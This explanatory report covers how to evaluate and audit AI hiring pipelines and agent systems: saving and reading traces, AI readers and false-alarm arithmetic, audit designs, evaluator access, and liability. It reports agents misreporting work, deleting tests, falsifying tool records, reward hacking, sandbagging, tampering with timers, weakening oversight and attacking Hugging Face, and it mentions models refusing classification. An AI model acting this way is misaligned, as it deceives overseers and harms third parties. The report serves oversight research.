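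If the vendor replaced all the software with one neural network that read the CV and returned a score, there would be fewer interactions to test but no record to inspect. The evaluator could still submit matched CVs and find that leave lowers the score, but she would have no simple way to tell whether the network had failed to register the leave or had registered it and penalised it. Dividing a system into parts can therefore make its failures easier to trace, even though it makes them harder to predict.

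The advantage depends on someone saving what passes between the parts. For each application, the vendor would need to keep the document reader's record, the criteria the retriever fetched, the full prompt, the language model's output, and a note of whether the recruiter opened the CV. If the vendor didn't save the criteria, an evaluator looking at a low score for an applicant who took leave couldn't tell whether the retriever hadn't fetched the rule or the language model hadn't applied it.

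## Reading the records when no person can read them all

Saved traces are only useful if someone reads them. In the fixed hiring pipeline, an evaluator could see most of what happened in one applicant's case by reading the record, criteria and explanation. If the vendor switches to an agent, each trace may contain dozens of searches, tool calls and passages of reasoning.

### What the final output leaves out

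Suppose the agent gives an applicant 74, the score a careful recruiter would have given. While scoring her, it searched her social media, learned that she was pregnant, and saved this in a file that the recruiter can open. The score is fair, but an evaluator who checked only scores would miss that the agent had revealed personal information to someone who had no need to know it.

*Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) lists several other failures that can occur during a run, including missed tool calls, drift away from a policy, and poor recovery from mistakes. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in their summary of *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation* (2026), also tell evaluators to examine the entire run, partly to find out whether the agent took shortcuts.

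An agent's own report can leave out a shortcut that its trace reveals. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes a programming agent that said it had converted a set of software tests, though its trace shows that it deleted one it had failed to convert. Such behaviour varies a lot between models. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, a benchmark called CheatBench puts the probability of cheating at 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. Those figures apply to the benchmark's tasks, and the rates may differ in an employer's own work.

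### How quickly the reading grows

If the hiring agent takes 40 steps per applicant and each step adds 500 words, one trace has 20,000 words. The traces for 1,000 applicants have 20 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,330 hours to read them, or roughly eight months of full-time work.

A complete record is longer still, because an agent usually receives everything from its earlier steps again at each new one. If the vendor saves the full input every time, the trace grows with the square of the number of steps:

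500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 410,000 words.

Most of the record is repetition, which software can hide from the reader. The vendor still has to keep it, because the TraceElephant tests showed that failures are harder to trace without the inputs.

Adding agents increases both the number of traces and the number of possible connections between agents. Ten agents that can all exchange messages form 45 pairs, while 1,200 agents form 719,400. Few of those pairs may ever communicate, but a reader may be unable to understand one agent's trace without reading another's.

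### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, agents that the AI developer OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, then examined the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. It is the most detailed public account of what it takes to review records on this scale.

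The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

Wijk and colleagues had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but went back twice and spent six days there in all. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. They greatly expanded and revised their report after each return visit, so a report based only on the first set would have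 been much poorer.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, each about three-quarters of an English word. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read. The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that OpenAI had to raise the investigators' processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied free, or about $300 per transcript including the analysis of the message board. Few outside evaluators could afford this without the developer's help.

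The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much to check thoroughly. Wijk and colleagues describe three problems with relying on it:

- The readers made errors and poor judgements that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and others probably remain.
- GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable.
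- The readers might have been deceptive. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators saw no sign of lying but doubt that they would have detected it.

They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the readers' errors. But nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available, so without the unreliable readers, most of the evidence would have gone unread.

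People also misread unfamiliar records. The investigators first thought a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent.

### Records that are wrong or incomplete

Even a perfect reader needs accurate transcripts. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool records that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to spot. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, and some ended early. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate them.

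To estimate how much was missing from their collection of transcripts, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Allowing for gaps within transcripts, they put their coverage at a little over 90%. This check works because it compares two separately stored records. It doesn't cover messages agents exchanged elsewhere, which the investigators think were a small minority.

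The hiring vendor could run the same kind of check by comparing its agent's traces with the search tool's and document reader's own logs. If a log shows a search that is missing from the trace, the evaluator should find out why before relying on the other traces.

### Testing the AI readers

To measure how often an AI reader is right, an evaluator needs traces that people have already checked. METR (2025) built such a collection, called MALT, from 10,919 runs of agents on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the runs. They judged 1,014 to be harmless and judged that the other 1,676 contained behaviour that could distort an evaluation. The main kinds were reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by cheating, and sandbagging, where it deliberately performs below its ability.

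Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and with the newer models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept METR's instructions nearly unchanged to make the results comparable, and added a second collection of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to classify any of the records. Different instructions might have prevented the refusals, but evaluators can't assume that the most capable model will comply.

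In METR's set-up, the reader scores each run from 0 to 10, and the evaluator chooses the score at which to flag a run. A lower cut-off catches more misconduct but also flags more harmless runs. METR estimated that its researchers had time to deal with false alarms on about 5% of harmless runs. At that false-positive rate, METR's best readers caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Hall and Thompson's strongest readers caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

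These are good results for software with simple instructions. But the 87% comes from only about 100 natural examples, so its margin of error is 6 or 7 points. METR's readers also missed some obvious cases. In one, a model gave the lowest possible suspicion score to a run in which the agent had tampered with the clock that timed its work.

The figure for sandbagging is less reliable. METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model remove references to the instruction from its reasoning. The resulting examples are often obvious, and a model that hid its ability without being told to might be much harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably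 tell which ones did.

Readers also detected less sandbagging when METR hid the agents' reasoning from them. This matters for outside evaluators because, as Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out, leading AI developers now release summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the original text.

A reader that recognises reward hacking and sandbagging may still miss unfair treatment, such as an agent searching harder for faults in the CVs of people who took parental leave, especially since each search could look reasonable by itself. The vendor would have to test its readers on that behaviour separately.

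### When most flags are wrong

A 5% false-positive rate sounds low, but its consequences depend on how common misconduct is. Assume that the vendor and its customers accumulate a million traces, that 0.1% of them are bad, and that an AI reader catches 98% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad traces | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Harmless traces | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
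| Total | 50,930 | 949,070 | 1,000,000 |

Only 980 of the 50,930 flags (1.9%) are right. If checking each flag takes ten minutes, checking them all takes about 8,500 hours.

The same reader would look excellent on MALT, where most of the reviewed runs contain misconduct. It would flag about 1,642 of the 1,676 bad runs and 51 of the 1,014 harmless ones, so 97% of its flags would be right. METR, which compiled MALT, warns that the proportions in the dataset don't reflect how often agents misbehave.

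The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the flags in the million traces to be right. MALT is too small to show that a reader has achieved this. Even if a reader flagged none of the 1,014 harmless runs, the upper bound on its false-positive rate would be about 0.3% by the rule of three. METR has another 8,229 runs that it presumes harmless, but it expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. Those nearly 500 mislabelled runs would far outnumber the eight or so false alarms expected at a 0.1% rate.

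Hall and Thompson draw a similar distinction. They conclude that the models they tested don't seem suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but that they are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is on average. The second half of this needs a qualification. To estimate prevalence, the evaluator has to correct for the reader's errors:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

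In the example, this gives (0.05093 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is correct. But if she believes the false-positive rate is 4.9% when it is really 5%, her estimate doubles to 0.2%. If she believes it is 5.1%, the estimate falls below zero. If 20% of traces were bad, the first mistake would give an estimate of 20.1%, which is close enough for most purposes. AI readers can therefore measure common faults well, but their estimates of rare ones may be mostly error.

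Real rates of misconduct can be low enough for this to matter. Zhang, of the research organisation Transluce, used AI judges to check about 8,600 real sessions with programming agents for cases where the agent oversold its success or weakened monitoring or review of its work without permission. The judges found severe cases of each behaviour in just under 2% of sessions in a public collection, and in 0.1% or fewer of Transluce's own sessions.

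If the judges wrongly called 1% of sessions severe, false alarms would make up about half of the cases in the public collection. An error rate that high seems unlikely, because the judges flagged at most one of Transluce's 3,671 sessions for weakening oversight. They would otherwise have flagged many more, unless Transluce's sessions were unusually easy to classify. Zhang had also designed the judges to avoid false alarms, giving each a written definition, a decision procedure and worked examples, and having them mark difficult cases as "tough calls".

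### Choosing what people read

The evaluator has to choose which traces people will read. Suppose she has time to read 300 of the million. A random sample gives her an unbiased estimate of how common faults are, but if 0.1% of traces are bad, she has a 74% chance of finding none. A targeted search, for example for traces that mention pregnancy, will probably find more bad traces, but she can't tell from those traces how common faults are. METR found MALT's natural examples of reward hacking partly by searching for keywords and suspicious scores, which is one reason METR can't use the collection to estimate rates. The evaluator could use both methods, as long as she calculates the rate from the random traces only.

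Random checks could also discourage misconduct. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to show that rare random audits can deter agents if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and agents can't learn in advance which runs will be audited. The penalty in the model comes from the agent's training objective. A vendor that rents its language model doesn't set that objective, so it would need the AI developer to act on the audit findings. The argument is theoretical, and the falsified records in the Hugging Face incident are a reason to doubt that evidence will always survive.

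A second AI reader can reduce the number of false alarms. If it checks only the 50,930 flagged traces, has the same error rates as the first, and makes its errors independently, it will flag about 960 bad traces and 2,500 harmless ones again. About 28% of the remaining flags will be correct, and people can check them all in under 600 hours. The second reader will also miss about 20 bad traces that the first one caught.

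That calculation depends heavily on the two readers making independent errors. If the second reader repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms, about 30,000 false alarms remain and only 3% of the flags are right. Two copies of one model will probably share many mistakes, so the evaluator should use models from different developers and measure how often they are wrong about the same traces. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models are lenient towards other models from the same company. If they are, a model from the company that built the agent is a poor choice of reader.

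The evaluator can measure how well readers detect faults by planting traces with known faults among the real ones, without telling the readers which they are. If a reader finds 92 of 100 planted traces, its detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 85% and 96%. The vendor can make the planted traces realistic by copying its own past faults, such as a record that omitted leave. The sandbagging research suggests that finding planted faults is only weak evidence that a reader would find faults a model conceals in ways nobody has thought to imitate.

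People should also read a random sample of the traces that no reader flagged. This won't confirm a high detection rate when bad traces are rare. If 300 unflagged traces are all harmless, up to 1% of all unflagged traces, or about 9,500, could still be bad. To bring that limit below 1,000, people would have to read about 2,850 without finding a bad one.

The sample is more useful for finding a common problem that the readers weren't told to look for. Suppose the agent skips the portfolio search for 2% of applicants because their CVs have an unusual layout. Readers looking for privacy violations would rarely flag the skipped search, but a sample of 300 traces would contain about six cases. The evaluator could then tell the readers to look for this fault and have them reread the whole collection.

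## Auditing a system that no single party can see whole

An evaluator can sample traces only if somebody gives them to her. In the hiring system, the vendor has the prompts and the criteria that its retriever fetched. The AI developer has the language model, the filter's supplier knows what its filter blocks, and only the employer knows who got an interview. An audit, a structured examination of a system against a stated standard, therefore begins with decisions about who will examine what, against which standard and with what access.

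### Choices before an audit begins

An auditor can work for the firm being audited or come from outside it. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) write in *Pragmatic auditing* that external audits cost more but seem to earn more trust, while internal audits encourage a firm to document its data, models and risks.

She can examine the system itself or the organisation that provides it. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a set of recommendations from Japan, draws this distinction. For the hiring product, an audit of the system might compare the scores of 200 matched records. An audit of the organisation might check whether anyone at the vendor is responsible for telling the document reader's supplier when an employer changes its criteria. The vendor could pass either audit and fail the other. Proposals for auditing the largest AI developers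 often concern the organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for example, deals with outside assessment of safety and security practices.

Timing matters because developers retrain AI systems after release. Ema and colleagues therefore want audits during operation as well as before it.

The standard is harder to settle. Ema and colleagues say that the parties need to agree on a definition of fairness beforehand. But Benbouzid and colleagues point out that an auditor who simply adopts the developer's definition can't find what it misses. For example, a vendor that defined fairness as equal average scores for men and women could pass even if its product penalised parental leave. Benbouzid and colleagues suggest having the developers write out why they think the system is good enough, so that the auditor can challenge their assumptions and evidence. She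 can also add her own tests, although this makes her audit harder to compare with others.

Some risks may not yet have a standard to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of auditing the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Fairness in hiring is easier to audit because anyone with the interview figures can apply the 80% rule, though passing that rule is far from enough to show that people are treated fairly.

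### Four audit designs and three faults

Suppose the hiring system has three faults, in parts that come from three firms:

- The AI developer's language model penalises gaps in employment unless a rule tells it not to.
- The vendor's retriever sometimes fails to fetch the rule that excuses parental leave.
- When the filter blocks an explanation that mentions pregnancy, staff at the filter's supplier read it.

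The language model's fault harms applicants who took leave only when the retriever fails too.

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed an audit for a firm to run on its own product before release. The firm's auditors set the scope, map the people involved, collect documents, test the system and reflect on what the firm should change. They can read code and early drafts that an outsider would rarely see. At the vendor, they could find the retriever's fault, which is in the firm's own software, and could detect the model's penalty by scoring matched records. They would learn about the filter's readers only if the supplier told them. They also work for a firm that wants to release the product. Benbouzid and colleagues doubt that an internal procedure can establish whether a system is really ethical when the participants choose their own principles.

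Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, propose checking whether behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The auditor can examine the reasons for a system's decisions, its code, or its effects on people. If the norm is the employer's promise to excuse leave, an auditor examining effects would find that some applicants lose points anyway. If the norm is privacy, the auditor might ask who reads the blocked explanations. But the auditor can't tell from the norm which firm's records to open, and the three firms may have published different principles.

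*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three audits whose results inform one another. A governance audit examines how the developer of a language model manages its work, a model audit examines the model before release, and an application audit examines a product that uses it. If the model audit reported the penalty for gaps, the application auditor would have a reason to check that the leave rule always arrives. The filter fits this design less well, because the design is meant for one developer and the hiring system has several. Auditing the whole system would take seven audits, with a governance audit and a model audit for each of the document reader, the language model and the filter, plus an application audit of the product.

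Neumann and Singh want evaluators to follow effects across the whole supply chain as well as test models. An auditor who did this would trace applications from firm to firm, looking for cascades in which harmless steps can lead to a harmful result. She could see how the retriever's lapse exposes the model's penalty, and that blocked explanations go to readers nobody had listed. But she would need records from every firm, and if the filter's supplier refused to share its records, the third fault would be hidden again.

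The table compares the designs. The entries are judgements based on what each design covers, not results of trials.

| Design | Model's penalty for gaps | Retriever's missing rule | Filter's readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit by the vendor | Likely to find it by scoring matched records | Likely to find it | Likely to miss them |
| Ethics-based audit of the vendor | Likely to find the effect on applicants | Finds it only by examining the software too | Finds them if privacy is in scope and the supplier answers |
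| Three layers, for the language model and the product | May find it before release | Likely to find it | Likely to miss them without a separate audit of the supplier |
| Audit of the supply chain | Likely to find how it combines with the missing rule | Likely to find it | Likely to find them if the supplier cooperates |

Suppliers may prefer one audit that all their customers can rely on. If the document reader's supplier has 50 customers, a shared report is far cheaper than 50 visits from auditors. But the document reader would probably pass a shared audit even though it leaves parental leave out of records, because the omission doesn't harm a customer that only wants a list of past jobs. A shared audit can establish what the component does, but the vendor still has to find out how that affects its own system.

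### How much an auditor needs to see

Benbouzid and colleagues divide an auditor's evidence into information that the developer discloses and experiments that the auditor runs herself. Disclosed documents are only as good as the people who wrote them, so she needs some access to check them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds:

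| Access | What it allows | In the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submitting inputs and seeing outputs | Sending in CVs and reading the scores |
| Grey-box | Seeing some internal information | Seeing how likely the language model thought each possible score |
| White-box | Inspecting, running and altering the whole model | Retraining the language model to see what penalties reappear |
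| Outside-the-box | Seeing how the developer built and tested the system | Reading the specification of the document reader's fields |

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that a rigorous audit requires more than querying the system. An auditor limited to queries has to guess which inputs will cause trouble, whereas one with the model's weights (its learned numbers) can calculate which changes to an input will push the model towards a failure. She can also retrain the model to see whether safety training has removed a harmful ability or only hidden it. Queries alone don't let an auditor study the components separately, so she may find a fault without finding its source. Information about how the developer built the system can also point her to problems she would not have thought to test for.

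Hopkins and colleagues showed that two different pairs of components can give identical scores to every application. In the parental-leave case, one pair might have a document reader that loses the leave, and the other a language model that penalises it. No number of queries to the finished system would then reveal which pair the vendor has. The auditor can find out from the record that passes from the document reader to the language model, without needing the model's weights, which are much more sensitive. For a system with many parts, access to what passes between them may be more useful than full access to any one of them.

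Giving auditors deeper access creates a security risk, because anyone who holds a developer's secrets is a target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers, possibly the same ones, later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers can reduce the risk of theft but not remove it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run experiments through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises, under contracts like those that auditors sign in other industries.

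Trade secrets are harder to protect, because the auditor may need the secret itself. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that information AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also bear on a model's risks, which has led to disputes and redactions. The filter's supplier could likewise object to sharing its list of blocked terms, because that list is the product it sells.

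Auditing also takes a lot of expert time. METR's index of its publications describes an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. An employer filling a few office jobs can't pay for that much expert time for each component.

These drawbacks strengthen the case for judging a system by its outcomes. An applicant who lost an interview because she took leave has the same complaint whichever component was responsible. An auditor can show that the complaint is justified by sending matched applications through the public application form, without learning any trade secrets. The vendor can't pass such a test by producing well-written documents.

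That argument is convincing for proving unfairness but much weaker for ruling it out, because a clean result covers only the applications the auditor thought to send. The vendor also can't tell from a bad result what to repair. Measuring outcomes can also require access. Matched applications from invented people will not show whom the recruiter would hire after an interview, and the auditor needs the employer's records to compare the interview rates of real applicants. An audit of outcomes is therefore a reasonable minimum, and the auditor should get access to the intermediate records if it finds a problem.

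### Evaluators inside AI developers

Negotiations over access are furthest along at the companies that build the most capable models. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks the four companies for more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations had involved.

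On 28 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR published a plan for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, under the plan, companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead the investigations of the worst ones or at least review them in depth. They would ask what happened, including whether the agents deceived anyone or might have gone further. They would then ask why, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause.

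The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR also wants experiments that leave out parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests quicker, narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

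This plan suits failures that come from one developer's training. Investigating the parental-leave case would instead mean interviewing people at the employer, the vendor and the document reader's supplier, and probably wouldn't involve training data.

METR's wider proposal followed on 14 October. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* invites developers to work with it on producing and publishing evidence about three questions:

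- what a developer's internal incidents show, and whether training may be suppressing the evidence of worse misbehaviour;
- whether its internal agents could do serious harm without being caught;
- how much AI is speeding up its development of more capable AI.

METR takes no payment for these assessments, although companies give it access and let it use their models for free. Reuters reported that METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

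The next day, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. This is the top tier of a system that Reuters describes:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
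| 3 | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | As in tier 2 | METR |

Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, since a bank can't refuse its examiner and METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

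Even METR's employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. The ban on customer data would be a serious problem for an auditor of the hiring system, who needs to know how real applicants fared. If fairness auditing copied the tier system, she would learn a great deal about the model without learning anything about the people it affects.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, shows what such access can achieve and where the public still has to take an evaluator's word. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought those models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while Anthropic had said it did not believe they had. An evaluator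 that needed Anthropic's permission to publish might not have been able to disagree so openly.

METR estimated that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this figure. According to the article, METR admits that readers must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. About six weeks before the review, Cotra had warned that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. A hiring vendor could create the same problem by publishing an auditor's finding of "no disparity" with the sample sizes blacked out, because readers couldn't tell whether the audit could have detected a 5-point gap.

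### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In September 2026, six technology companies made a pledge at the White House that includes working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but the pledge is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an uneven balance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, with no uniform rules. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

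The way assessors are paid makes this worse. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) observes that many assessors are small and depend on the companies whose products they judge. Some may own shares in those companies or hope to work there later. The paper cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and ignored signs of fraud. METR relies on donors instead of fees, and they committed about $71 million over six months in 2026, but few auditors of hiring software could raise that much.

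Koivula and Tlaie prefer the example of German boiler inspection. After an explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. Employers that use the same screening product could form a similar association. If an audit cost $60,000, 200 employers would pay $300 each, and the association, rather than the vendor, would choose the auditor. The employers would still want a favourable report, since they use the product, so rejected applicants would also need a say in choosing the auditor.

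Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation in the results. An honest, independent auditor with full access would still face that problem, because independence doesn't improve the underlying tests.

### Providers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. For the hiring system, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The Act classifies AI for selecting job applicants as high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban.

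The vendor must manage foreseeable risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and tell applicants that it uses the system. If the employer puts its own name on the product or substantially modifies it, the employer becomes a provider and takes on the vendor's duties.

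The Act covers the other suppliers through their dealings with the vendor. The provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, though some free and open-source tools are exempt. Developers of general-purpose models must also give documentation to firms that build on those models. The vendor could use these rules to find out which fields the document reader has and who reads the explanations that the filter blocks. The rules don't clearly require anyone to test what the components do together, except through the vendor's general duty to manage risk.

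The Act also does not require an outside audit of this system. Under the adopted text, the provider of a hiring system checks its own compliance, although Ema and colleagues, writing when the Act was still a draft, understood it to require reports from independent auditors for high-risk systems. The Act also lets firms delete logs after six months unless other rules require them to wait longer. An employer with 1,000 applicants a month needs almost nine months of data to detect a 5-point gap in scores, so one that kept logs only for the legal minimum could lose the evidence before it had enough.

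A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and those for hiring systems will apply from 2 December 2027. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. If an auditor examined the hiring system's language model once a year and the developer updated it every three months, the auditor would miss three of the year's four versions.

### When agents call other firms' agents

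The AI Act sets duties but doesn't settle who compensates an applicant. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars firms that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending such claims by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that laws like these assume a single agent with an identifiable developer and a human who authorised it, and that neither assumption holds for systems made of several firms' agents.

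Suppose the vendor's agent asks another firm's reference-checking agent whether an applicant worked continuously. That agent asks a third firm's records agent, which correctly reports two years without pay. The reference checker then tells the vendor's agent that she was out of work for two years, and the vendor's agent lowers her score. The harm comes from the exchange between the three agents, even though each did its job.

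Srinivasan identifies three legal doctrines that would struggle with such a case:

- Product liability for component parts assumes that a manufacturer chose fixed parts in advance. Here an agent chose them during the run, so a court would have to decide whether the vendor "assembled" a product with parts it had never specified.
- An employer or other principal is liable for an agent's acts that it authorised. The vendor authorised the call to the reference checker, but nobody at the vendor authorised the call to the records agent.
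- Several wrongdoers can be jointly liable, but a court needs evidence of what each contributed, and exchanges between agents often leave no log.

AB 316 stops all three firms from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it doesn't settle which of them should pay. Srinivasan sees a similar gap in the AI Act, because responsibility spreads across providers of models, systems and tools, and none of them can see the whole chain of decisions.

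Her claim that no human chose the combination is too broad for many products. If the vendor limits its agent to a list of approved services, a person chose the possible partners, and a court could reasonably hold the vendor responsible for that choice. The claim is more convincing when an approved service calls other agents, since a vendor that approves the reference checker doesn't control which agents the reference checker calls.

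Srinivasan proposes logging every exchange between agents, including who acted, on what instructions and with what result, and giving each agent a verifiable identity that links it to its developer. Some of the technical groundwork exists. NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, and the open-source project OpenTelemetry has published common formats for recording what agents do. Few laws require firms to use such standards or formats.

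Even with complete logs, current methods of failure attribution often identify the wrong step, so a court that relied on one might hold the wrong firm liable. This is a reason to consider another of Srinivasan's suggestions, that legislators decide in advance how to allocate liability. Suppose a court awards the applicant $10,000 and finds the vendor 50% at fault, the reference checker 30% and the records firm 20%. If each firm pays only its share and the records firm is bankrupt, she gets $8,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $10,000 from the vendor, which then has to recover what it can from the others. A third option is to presume that the developer of the agent that started the chain bears the main responsibility. The applicant would then not have to prove which agent was at fault, and the vendor would have a reason to insist on logs from the firms its agent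 calls.

Those logs would create a privacy risk. A complete log of this case would leave three firms with a record that the applicant went two years without pay, and perhaps why. A logging requirement would therefore have to limit what the firms record about each exchange, how long they keep it and who can read it.
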